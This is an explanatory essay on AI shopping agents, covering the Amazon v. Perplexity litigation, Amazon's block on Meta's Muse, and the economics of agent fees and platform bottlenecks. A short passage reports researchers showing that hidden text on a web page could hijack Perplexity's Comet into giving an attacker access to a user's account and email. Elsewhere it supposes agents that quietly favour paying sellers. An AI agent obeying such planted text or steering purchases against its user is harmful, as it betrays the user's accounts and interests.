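Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to buy something. He also said Rufus was on track to bring in more than $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, meaning sales Amazon would not otherwise have made. Amazon later raised the figure to about $12 billion. It counted over 300 million Rufus users in 2025, so the extra sales come to roughly $40 per user.

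The 60% figure has the same weakness as Walmart's figure for Sparky, because people who ask which of two pushchairs folds smaller are probably about to buy one anyway. Amazon could measure the assistant's effect properly by hiding it from a random group of customers and comparing their spending with everyone else's.

Even a perfect measurement of incremental sales would not show whether shoppers were better off. The table gives four invented cases, and its last column shows how much the assistant changes the shopper's net value.

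| What the assistant does | Amazon's sales | Shopper's net value |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a $40 kettle as good as the $60 one the shopper was about to buy on Amazon | -$20 | +$20 |
| Finds a $20 spare part, worth $30 to the shopper, that they could not have found alone | +$20 | +$10 |
| Sells the shopper a $55 toaster they would have bought elsewhere for $50 | +$55 | -$5 |
| Persuades the shopper to buy a $25 milk frother that is worth $10 to them | +$25 | -$15 |

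Amazon's sales rise by $80, all from the toaster and the frother, which together leave their buyers $20 worse off. The kettle and the spare part together leave shoppers $30 better off but add no net sales for Amazon. Real purchases could benefit shoppers far more than these do, since many extra sales must come from people finding things they wanted. But a manager who rewards the assistant's developers for incremental sales would count the kettle as a failure.

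To estimate how much a shopper gained, Amazon would need to know what the shopper would otherwise have bought, at what price, and how satisfied they were later. It has some of this information, including returns and its own prices, but it knows much less about what the shopper would have found at another store. An outside agent could compare Amazon's offer with those of other stores.

### How the dispute with Perplexity began

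Perplexity first sent an agent into Amazon's store in 2024. Its "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba. Customers risked trouble with returns because the orders were not in their own accounts. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

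In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. Amazon noticed it in August and asked Perplexity to identify the assistant when it visited Amazon. Perplexity refused. Amazon then put up a technical barrier, and according to Kaba, Perplexity got around it within 24 hours by releasing a new version of Comet.

Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that every browser sends to each website it visits to describe what kind of browser it is. Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so Amazon could not easily distinguish the assistant from a person using Chrome. In the letter, Kaba demands that Perplexity identify the assistant and also "respect decisions Amazon makes" about agents in its store. Identifying the assistant in the string would therefore not have guaranteed it access, and would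 have made it easier for Amazon to block.

In the letter, Amazon also warns that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and says it does not let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. Amazon objects that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, and cites reports that criminals could hijack the assistant.

Perplexity published the letter and accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

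### How Comet shops

The case depended on where each part of Comet runs. Suppose a user asks it to find a 12-pack of batteries on Amazon. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant works roughly as follows.

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page.
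3. It sends the screenshot from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. An AI model on those servers works out what to do next and sends back an instruction, such as clicking on a certain product.
5. The browser carries out the instruction, and Amazon's server receives the click from the user's computer.

The steps repeat until the batteries are in the basket. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of the store and determine where to click, but they never contact Amazon. Rijo notes that the judges took their clearest account of this design from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). In it, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in asking the court to side with Perplexity.

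### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop Comet from shopping in its store during the case. Judge Maxine Chesney granted it on 9 March 2026. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). Retail Insight Network reports that the order was on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

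At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that Perplexity must be the one accessing Amazon, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection between the user's computer and Perplexity. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, argues that the shopping stops only because of how Perplexity built the product. Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's own computer. The assistant would then keep working without the connection, and Amazon would probably be just as unhappy with it.

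On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. The three judges held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, and they did not decide whether it had authorisation. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. The judges considered the assistant a tool that the user was using to enter Amazon's store. In their view, Perplexity did not enter the store by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

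Amazon had relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept using the site after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop. Perplexity's conduct looks similar, since it quickly got around Amazon's barrier. But Power's own systems directly caused messages to go out on Facebook, while Comet's requests went through the user's computer. The judges also considered a case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. They thought Comet's assistant did more than passively collect data, though Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

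The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, so if Perplexity had broken it, a customer who told Comet to buy batteries might have helped commit a crime. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant this one to cover such customers.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Customers may blame Amazon when they receive the wrong product, but they would blame an assistant they chose to use for its own poor service, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). The judges found limited evidence of a security risk and thought an injunction would harm the public by reducing consumers' choice.

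On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, FindLaw reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The ruling Amazon had challenged relied on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so evidence against that finding could revive the hacking claims. Constantin adds that Amazon now relies more on contract law.

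### What the ruling leaves open

The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, using the evidence gathered so far, and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss.

They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, the contract that customers accept when they open an account. That contract could matter more than the hacking law, the CFAA. The data company hiQ won an appeal against LinkedIn under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts. Perplexity could likewise win under the CFAA and still have to keep its agent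 off Amazon.

Contracts also put customers at risk, because if the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user is also the one breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises this problem in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). He worries that people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without studying its terms, but he also thinks a store needs some legal power to keep out visitors who would harm it. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close their account, and they might lose years of order history and digital purchases.

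The legal question is harder for agents that run in a company's data centre. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so its requests to a store come from Meta's computers rather than the user's. In Comet's case, the judges gave great weight to the fact that requests came from the user's computer, and Cooley warns that agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk.

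Meta could still argue that its users are in charge. Goldman recalls a case in which customers recorded television programmes on Cablevision's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. But he also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. RMG lost even though, as Goldman reads the case, the brokers ran the software themselves with some help from RMG.

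The distinction makes little practical difference to a shopper, because the same request could lead to the same batteries at the same price whether the browser runs on a laptop or in a data centre. It is also a poor guide to who is in control. Educated Guesswork notes that a browser maker can change its software remotely and could even send instructions the user never asked for, while the traffic would still come from the user's computer. An agent could therefore pass the court's test while favouring whichever seller pays its operator. The ruling may also encourage companies to build agents that run on people's own devices, which could give users more control if they can choose the model.

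### The block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta launched it. Bishop reported the block that night in GeekWire, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had accepted as customers.

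Constantin collects Amazon's objections to Muse from several reports. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store and that Muse does not identify itself. It also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and accuses Muse of scraping data from their accounts. Finally, Amazon complains that Muse bypasses its personalised pages and shows people products without regard to their shopping history.

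Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block, but it had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". This is compatible with Amazon's complaint, because Meta's system still stores the passwords, and Amazon can reasonably object to another company holding them at all. A shopping-only password that the customer could cancel at any time would solve much of this problem, but Amazon would have to offer it.

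The complaint about personalisation is less convincing. Amazon has a record of what a customer has bought from it, but Muse may have other useful information, such as that the customer has just moved into a smaller flat. Neither record is complete, and a customer who sends Muse to the store has chosen to rely on Muse's. They can still open Amazon's app when they prefer its suggestions.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's first service well, because it placed orders through its own accounts, much as a delivery company stands between a restaurant and a diner. It fits Comet less well, because Comet works inside the customer's own account and the customer deals with Amazon directly. Amazon's Buy for Me fits the comparison very well, yet Amazon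 listed some brands' products there without asking them first.

The block leaves shoppers worse off even if their agent is loyal. If the best television for a user is on Amazon, an agent that cannot shop there will buy the second-best one elsewhere, just as an agent biased by a fee might. The user can avoid this by checking Amazon themselves, but then the agent saves them less time.

Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Muse, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). But Jassy told investors in October 2025 that he expected Amazon to work with outside agents over time. He complained that they lacked customers' shopping history and often got prices and delivery dates wrong. Amazon could fix both problems by giving the agents access to its data, so his complaint is also a reason to cooperate with them.

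### What other stores allow

Other companies have drawn the line in different places.

| Company | What outside agents may do |
|---|---|
| QVC | Complete purchases |
| Walmart | Recommend its goods in ChatGPT and Gemini, but Walmart runs the basket and the payment |
| Tapestry | Sell its goods through Google's AI tools, but not use its own checkout |
| Shopify | Prepare an order, with a final review by a person before payment (a notice it added in July 2025) |
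| eBay | Place orders without human review only if eBay has given permission (since February 2026) |
| Delta and United | Not buy tickets |
| Resy | Not book tables; it has warned that it will delete users' accounts |

Several of these rules restrict only one step of the purchase. A store worried about mistaken orders can require a person to approve each one, as Shopify does, and still let agents read its prices. Comet's users could also have approved their own baskets. Amazon's block on Muse is much broader because it keeps the agent out of the store even when the user approves every payment.

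The stricter companies in the table do not necessarily have worse motives. Airlines lose money when software holds seats that nobody buys, and restaurants suffer when bots book tables to resell them. Amazon also stores payment details for hundreds of millions of people, so its accounts are a more attractive target than a small shop's.

### Security or advertising?

Amazon's security concerns are real. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that hidden text on a Reddit page could trick Comet into giving an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Nobody yet knows how to prevent such attacks completely. A hijacked agent logged in to Amazon could order goods for a thief or post fake reviews, and some of the victims would ask Amazon for their money back.

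Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious flaws and Amazon does not sue their makers. The blog's author used to work at Mozilla and openly sides with users who want to control how they see a website. The comparison with browsers is also imperfect, because developers can usually fix a browser flaw within days, but the weakness that lets hidden text mislead an AI model remains.

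Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is also reasonable, because a store that knows it is dealing with an agent can watch for unusual orders and help investigate mistakes. But browsers commonly disguise themselves. Vivaldi and Brave often present themselves as Chrome because some websites treat unfamiliar browsers badly, and the string Chrome sends to identify itself also names two older rivals. Perplexity had reason to fear similar treatment, since Amazon wanted its assistant to identify itself partly so that Amazon could block it. Amazon's case for disclosure would be stronger if it promised to admit agents that identified themselves and met a published security standard.

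The main alternative explanation is that Amazon blocks outside agents for money. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Favouring its own assistant over rivals that need access to its store would be self-preferencing. Perplexity has an obvious interest in making this argument, but an agent can skip the sponsored products at the top of a page, and advertisers who pay for each click will not want to pay for clicks by software.

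A store profits from blocking an agent if enough of the agent's users then shop there in person. Suppose the store earns $5 from selling an item and another $3 from the ads a person sees while shopping. If an agent buys the item, the store earns only the $5. If the store blocks the agent, it earns $8 from each user who comes in person and nothing from those who buy elsewhere. Blocking is therefore more profitable if more than five-eighths of the users, or 62.5%, come in person. A store that most people visit out of habit might keep 80% of them and earn an average of $6.40 per blocked user. A small shop that kept 20% would average $1.60, so it would earn more by allowing the agent.

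Advertising revenue could explain why Amazon blocks agents that QVC admits, even if both face the same hackers. The contrast is only suggestive, because Amazon also has more to protect. Airlines ban agents too, although they earn far less from advertising, but they sell extra legroom and luggage during booking and so have their own reasons to want a person on the page.

Amazon's behaviour in other settings is better evidence of why it blocks outside agents. Amazon offers a data service to websites that advertise its products for a commission, but the terms forbid apps that "emulate Amazon's own shopping app functionality", as Educated Guesswork notes. That rule also applies to apps with no AI in them, so fear of hijacked agents cannot explain it. Amazon also listed small brands' products in Buy for Me without asking them, which it would not have done if it believed that an agent should enter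 a store only with the owner's consent.

These examples suggest that Amazon wants to control how people shop for its goods, and that security is only one of its reasons. They do not show how much of the motive is advertising. A store could want control simply because customers blame it when an order goes wrong, as they might have when Perplexity used its own accounts.

Future agreements could help show whether Amazon blocks outside agents for security reasons. Suppose two agents identify themselves and pass the same security test, but only one shows Amazon's sponsored products or pays Amazon a fee. If Amazon admitted only that one, security could not be the reason for blocking the other. If it admitted both, its critics would have a much weaker case.

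The claim that outside agents serve shoppers badly is easier to test. Researchers could give the same shopping lists to Comet, Amazon's assistant and people shopping without an agent, then compare prices, delivery times and the number of returns. Amazon already has most of these figures for the orders it traced to Comet.

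## Who gains: prices, fees and the ownership of platforms

Amazon's dispute over outside agents is partly about who takes a cut of each purchase. Agents can make it cheaper for a buyer and a seller to find each other and agree on terms. That saving may go to the buyer as a lower price, to the seller as a higher margin, or to the agent's operator as a fee. Who gets it depends largely on how many agents can reach the same buyer.

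### The cost of making a deal

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people who use a market have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its word. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. In 2025, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argued in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost, because an agent can request many quotes at once and its only expense is computing power. An agent could start bargaining over a summer rental more than a year ahead. It could also reduce the profit that firms make from customers' mistakes, for example by moving someone off a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own.

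Easier search does not always lower prices. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between shops, although many economists had expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues note that better search can even raise prices when products differ. A reader who will take any detective novel can buy the cheapest, but if an agent finds the exact out-of-print edition a reader loved as a child, the seller faces no competition and can charge more.

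The price of the agent is also uncertain. Good estate agents can charge a percentage of the sale because they are scarce. Software is cheap to copy, so competition should push an AI agent's fee down towards its running costs. But if extra computing gets better deals, fees could rise with the size of the purchase. The agent could also be free and funded by advertising, in which case sellers would still pay to reach buyers.

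*The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) focuses on which agents can deal with which. It describes a hypothetical world in which every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. Someone who puts off changing tax advisers because they would have to explain their finances again could leave the explaining to the assistant. If any agent could deal with any other, people would depend less on marketplaces such as Amazon. The remaining middlemen would have to compete hard because customers could switch easily.

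The alternative is a set of "walled gardens", in which a few companies decide which businesses their users' agents can contact. Meta moved in this direction in March 2025, when it gave businesses free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. Rothschild's separate comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, argues that platforms that restrict communication between agents can keep a disproportionate share of the gains. Rothschild and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI assistants but has a much smaller shopping business than Amazon, so it has less to lose from open markets.

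### Dividing one sale

A hypothetical sale shows how much market structure matters. A buyer values a coffee grinder at $120, and it costs the seller $70 to supply, so any sale between them creates $50 of value. The seller spends $15 on advertising to reach the buyer and charges $100.

| How the seller reaches the buyer | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains | Advertising platform or agent receives |
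|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising at $15 a sale | $100 | $20 | $15 | $15 |
| Competing agents at $2 a sale | $87 | $33 | $15 | $2 |
| One agent that controls access, at $20 a sale | $100 | $20 | $10 | $20 |

When agents compete, the seller saves $13 on each sale, but the buyer benefits only if sellers compete too. If they do, a seller that kept its price at $100 would lose customers to one that charged $95, because agents would notice the difference at once. Competition could keep pushing the price down until sellers again made only $15 per sale, as they did before. If sellers didn't compete, the price could stay at $100 and the seller would make $28 per sale.

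In the last row, the seller absorbs the higher fee because other shops still charge $100. If every seller had to pay the agent $20, they might all raise the price to $105. The buyer would then gain $15, the seller $15 and the agent $20. Either way, the agent's operator receives more than the advertising platform did, although the agent may be better at finding the grinder.

The total is $50 in every case, because fees and prices only move money between the parties. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which tests AI buyers on deliberately complicated prices, uses the same accounting and adds the cost of computing. Suppose an agent uses $3 of computing to find the same grinder $5 cheaper. The buyer is $2 better off, but the seller is $5 worse off, so together they have lost $3. A lower price helps the buyer but doesn't necessarily make the economy more productive.

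A high fee does destroy value when it prevents a sale. If another buyer values a grinder at $85 and it costs $70 to supply, the sale would create $15 of value. A $20 fee is more than that, so no price would leave both buyer and seller better off, and the sale doesn't happen.

### The competitive bottleneck

An operator can charge the $20 fee if its users single-home, meaning they use only one agent. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) calls this general problem a competitive bottleneck. Suppose half of all shoppers use agent X, half use agent Y, and nobody uses both. A seller that refuses to pay X loses X's users, because it can't reach them through Y. So although X and Y compete for shoppers, each has a monopoly over sellers' access to its users.

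Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, quote Armstrong, who calls this "monopoly power over providing access to their singlehoming customers". Armstrong also expected platforms to pass much of the fee revenue on to users, because platforms have to compete for users. In the example, X might spend $18 of its $20 fee on cashback and free services to keep users from moving to Y. The buyer would then gain $38, the seller $10 and X $2. A bottleneck can therefore be very good for shoppers while it reduces sellers' profits and keeps some sellers out of the market.

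Belleflamme and Peitz give a formula for how platforms compete for users when buyers and sellers each join only one of two similar platforms. The fee for a user is

c + t - b

Here c is the cost of serving the user, t measures how strongly users prefer one platform to the other, and b is what the user's presence is worth to sellers. If serving a user costs $5, t is $10 and the user is worth $12 to sellers, the user pays $3. If the user is worth $15 or more, the platform would give the service away or even pay people to join. This helps explain why companies offer assistants for free even when they are expensive to run. A higher t raises the fee, so users pay more when they are more loyal to a platform.

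Sellers do not always lose when they can join several platforms. Belleflamme and Peitz compare markets where sellers must choose one of two platforms with markets where they can join both. Letting sellers join both can help sellers and hurt buyers, or help everyone, depending on the market. They also cite personal computers as an apparent exception to the bottleneck. Most people use one operating system and most developers write for several, yet the makers of operating systems charge developers little and earn their money from users. An operator that earns its money from subscriptions would fit this pattern. However, Belleflamme and Peitz's model uses membership fees, while operators such as Meta plan to charge for each transaction, so its exact results may not apply to them.

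### What Amazon's sellers pay

Amazon is the closest existing example of a bottleneck in online shopping. Sellers can list their goods on eBay or Walmart's site, but those listings won't reach a customer who only looks on Amazon. Amazon charges most sellers a commission of 8% to 15% of the price. The research firm Marketplace Pulse estimated that in 2022 a typical seller also paid 20% to 35% for storage and delivery and up to 15% for advertising, so that Amazon often received more than half of the sale price. In its 2023 antitrust lawsuit, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that many sellers paid close to half of their revenue to Amazon. Amazon disputed the case.

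On a $100 grinder, a seller might pay Amazon $15 in commission, $25 for delivery and $10 for advertising. The seller would otherwise have to buy delivery elsewhere, but the advertising is harder to justify from the shopper's point of view. If every grinder maker spends $10 to appear above the others, they may end up in much the same order as before, with higher costs. The 4% fee reported for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout would have been $4 on the same grinder, although the seller still had to arrange delivery and might have advertised elsewhere.

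Amazon also passes some of its income on to shoppers, as Armstrong's theory predicts, through fast delivery and low prices on many of its own goods. But shoppers may be paying for part of this. The FTC alleged that Amazon penalises sellers that offer lower prices on other sites. Such penalties would lead sellers to include Amazon's fees in their prices elsewhere, so people who never shop on Amazon would pay them too.

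The same could happen with agents. Say half of a seller's grinders sell through an agent that charges $20 and half through agents that charge $2. If the seller must set the same price everywhere, its average fee is $11, and it must charge $96 to earn $15 a sale. Buyers who use the $2 agents would then pay $9 more than the $87 the seller could otherwise charge them. The $20 agent would look no worse to its users, because its prices would match everyone else's.

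### When comparing prices became easy

Early price-comparison websites give some evidence that easier search can help buyers. In the mid-1990s, websites began to compare the prices of term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period. A customer filled in one medical questionnaire and saw quotes from many companies, which previously only brokers could see. In *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, Brown and Goolsbee (2000) studied policies sold from 1992 to 1997. Their records did not show who had looked online, so they estimated internet use from each buyer's age, state, job and income.

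A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of a group online lowered the group's average price for term life insurance by up to 5%. Overall, Brown and Goolsbee estimate that the internet cut term life prices by 8% to 15% and saved consumers at least $115 million to $215 million a year. Two checks support their explanation that comparison sites lowered prices. Internet use had no such effect before the sites opened, and it had none on whole life insurance, a more complicated product that the sites did not cover.

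Differences between prices grew at first and shrank later. Brown and Goolsbee explain this with a model in which some customers can see every price and others must spend time or money looking. If nobody compares, every company can charge the monopoly price. Once a few people compare, some companies cut prices to win them while others keep charging the rest more. As more people compare, most companies in the model have to cut their prices, which also lowers prices for people who don't compare.

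Term life insurance is easy to compare because policies are much alike and price is most of what matters. Sofas and winter coats are harder to compare, as is whole life insurance, which the sites left out. Agents can compare products that are much harder to describe in a form, so they might extend the effect to more markets. But they might also rank products by criteria the buyer never sees, whereas the insurance sites just listed the quotes.

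### How sellers fought back

Sellers of computer parts responded to price comparison in a less helpful way. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small shops that found most of their customers through Pricewatch, a site that sorted products from cheapest to most expensive. They recorded the site's prices hourly for a year and obtained sales and cost figures from one company. When that company raised the price of its cheapest memory chips by 1%, their sales fell by roughly 20% or more.

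Such sensitive customers should leave sellers almost no profit. A standard rule for a seller with one product is

(price - cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

where elasticity is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. An elasticity of 20 gives a profit margin of 5%. Ellison and Ellison calculate that margins of 3% to 6% might be expected on this basis, but the company's average was about 12%.

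Sellers raised their margins by making prices harder to compare. Some listed a chip for $1 and charged $40 for shipping. After Pricewatch limited the shipping charge, one shop warned that orders sent at the standard rate might take two weeks to arrive. Others charged a 20% fee for returns, or listed a basic chip at a very low price and steered visitors towards a better one. One shop ticked several upgrades in advance, so customers had to find and untick them to get the advertised price.

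The cheap chips helped to sell the expensive ones. Shoppers could search Pricewatch for the lowest price but not for a decent chip with a reasonable returns policy, so many used it to pick a few shops and then chose a better chip from one of them. A shopping agent could search for the decent chip directly and add up the full cost, including shipping and returns. That would remove much of the advantage of a $1 listing, as long as the agent can find every charge before it pays.

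### Sellers that adapt to agents

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, October 2026) used a simulated car-rental market to test what happens when sellers can change their prices in response to agents. Language models played 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged a low daily rate and made up the money with two fees. One was a refuelling charge, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves. The other was for extras that the company had selected by default, which an assistant could cancel online.

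Half of the renters received an assistant. When the companies could not change their terms, these renters spent $13.70 less for each day they needed a car. When the companies could change them, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5 of that came from lower rental bills. The other $3.70 came from avoiding expensive taxis, which renters without an assistant sometimes had to take because they failed to finish a booking. The companies raised the daily rate by $4.40 and lowered their fees, which recovered roughly half of the fee income they had lost.

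Economists have long worried that people without such help would pay for those who have it. If a company earns $10 from each customer's hidden fee and half of its customers learn to avoid it, the company must raise its daily rate by $5 to break even, which leaves customers who still pay the fee $5 worse off. In the simulation, though, renters without an assistant paid only $0.40 more on average, and the true effect could have been zero. The companies cut the fees for everyone, so renters who never cancelled anything also benefited.

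Huang and Xiao had expected a burden of $3.60, based on a simpler simulation in which sellers followed fixed rules. In a version where renters never read the terms and companies defended their fees, people without an agent paid $5.60 more. The renters in that version may be more realistic, because those in the main experiment read the small print on 82.5% of days, while studies of real shoppers find that at most 1% open a software licence. The main result is therefore weak evidence that people without agents won't pay more.

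The companies could also defeat the assistants simply by accepting cancellations only by phone. Assisted renters then cancelled on time in at most 13% of cases, compared with 97% without this restriction. Assistants that can make phone calls might overcome it, but a company could then find another obstacle.

Prices can rise even if no seller hides anything. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* models a market with a premium, a middle and a basic product. An assistant may show the middle product beside the premium one to some shoppers and beside the basic one to others, but the middle product's maker must charge everyone the same price. Suppose 60 shoppers would pay $60, and 40 more would buy only at $35. The maker earns $3,600 by selling to the 60 and $3,500 by selling to all 100, so it keeps the price at $60 even though more shoppers see the product.

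In the same model, an accurate assistant can leave a shopper worse off. Suppose someone used to compare a premium coat with a basic one and bought the premium coat, worth $200 to them, for $122. An assistant now shows them the premium coat at $120 next to another that is worth $178 to them and costs $105. Both are good recommendations, and the premium coat is still the better deal. But the $15 difference in price stands out more than the difference in quality, so the shopper buys the cheaper coat and gains $73 instead of the $78 they gained before. An agent that chose for them would avoid this mistake, though sellers could respond by raising prices.

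### What small sellers could gain or lose

Agents could help small businesses that can't afford to advertise. A person looking for a caterer may check only the first few names, while an agent can ask every caterer in town whether it can serve a nut-free meal for 40 people. Amazon's Shop Direct offers small shops another way to reach customers. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* reports that it shows Amazon customers more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. Amazon still controls where those products appear.

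Better information can also shut good sellers out. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) models a market in which each customer's experience guides later customers. If early customers have a bad experience, others may never try the seller, which then has no chance to correct the impression. Suppose a good caterer disappoints one customer in five through bad luck, and agents avoid any caterer whose first review is bad. Out of 1,000 good new caterers, agents would avoid about 200 after their first review. Some human customers would still try those caterers because they ignore reviews or want someone nearby, but agents that share the same information could all avoid them at once.

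An operator could reduce this problem by occasionally sending a customer to a seller with few reviews. That customer would take a risk that gives later customers better information, so a loyal agent would need the user's permission or a discount from the seller that makes the risk worthwhile. Rothschild and colleagues expect honest customer feedback to become very valuable as advertising matters less, and they expect businesses to compete for early customers with better prices or service. The operator would see feedback on many sellers, while each seller would see only its own.

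Large companies can also run more agents and automate on a scale that small competitors can't match, as *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out. A large retailer might test thousands of product descriptions against popular shopping agents every night, while a family shop might struggle to test even one. A high fee also does more damage to businesses with thin margins. A $20 fee would wipe out the $15 a shop earns on a grinder, but a manufacturer that sells directly and earns $40 would still make a profit.

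### Sales, profits and wealth

Sales could become more concentrated if agents keep choosing the same few products, as they often did in the ACES tests. The favoured sellers might not make more profit, though, because the operator could take most of the gain in fees. Profits could also become more concentrated while sales spread out, if thousands of small shops all pay the same operator.

Spreading sales more evenly among sellers does not always help shoppers. In Affonso's simulation, the worst of six sellers made 5.5% of the sales when the platform ranked products by quality. When the platform could sell the top places, that seller's share rose to 18.6%, above the 16.7% it would have had in an even split, and shoppers were worse off.

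Profits add to the wealth of the households that own the companies. According to Federal Reserve estimates for 2025, the richest 10% of US households own about 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, and the richest 1% own about half. The poorer half own about 1%. These figures leave out most shares in workplace pensions, which are spread more widely but still belong mainly to better-off households.

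Suppose agents' fees raise operators' profits by $1 billion a year, and shoppers pay all of it through higher prices. If the poorer half of households do 30% of the shopping, they pay $300 million and receive about $10 million as shareholders. If the richest tenth do 25%, they pay $250 million and receive about $870 million. This ignores taxes and foreign shareholders, but most people would clearly lose more as shoppers than they would gain as shareholders.

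The effect is much smaller if the money comes from other large companies. When a seller pays $15 to an agent's operator instead of an advertising platform, the profit moves between companies owned mostly by the same wealthy households. Profits could become very concentrated in one operator without much change in the gap between rich and poor. If competing agents instead cut the price of the grinder by $13, the money would move from shareholders to shoppers, and the gap would narrow slightly.

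Operators also differ in who owns them. Anyone with a pension fund that tracks the stock market probably owns a little of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, though Mark Zuckerberg alone owns about 13% of Meta. Ordinary savers have much less access to private companies such as OpenAI. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation about 26%, while employees and other investors held the rest. A fee paid to OpenAI would therefore partly benefit a charity, as well as some very rich investors.

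Shopping fees would have to become very large to change the overall distribution of wealth. In the earlier example, OpenAI would earn $400 million a month from a 4% fee, or $4.8 billion a year. Even if all of that were profit and investors valued it at 25 times annual earnings, it would add $120 billion to the company's value. That is less than 0.1% of the total wealth of US households, which is more than $170 trillion. Fees could still matter a great deal to a seller or to a family on a tight budget.

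### Lock-in through the profile

An operator can keep charging high fees only if its users stay. A preference profile gives them a good reason to stay, because a new agent would start without details such as a nut allergy or a narrow staircase. Suppose a new agent needs 40 purchases to learn a user's preferences, and makes a choice that is $2 worse each time. Switching then costs the user $80. If the old agent's biased choices cost the user $1 on each of 50 purchases a year, switching pays off only after about 19 months.

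Operators can also make leaving harder in ways that help the user. An agent with a record of a user's tastes saves them time, but the same record makes it harder to switch to another agent. Shahidi and colleagues call a store-run agent a "bowling-shoe" agent because customers only borrow it. They expect it to work better inside its own store but to tie customers to that store. A customer who switches from Amazon to Walmart, for instance, cannot bring the record of their returns held by Amazon's assistant. An agent that the user takes from store to store avoids this, but the user may then depend on its operator instead.

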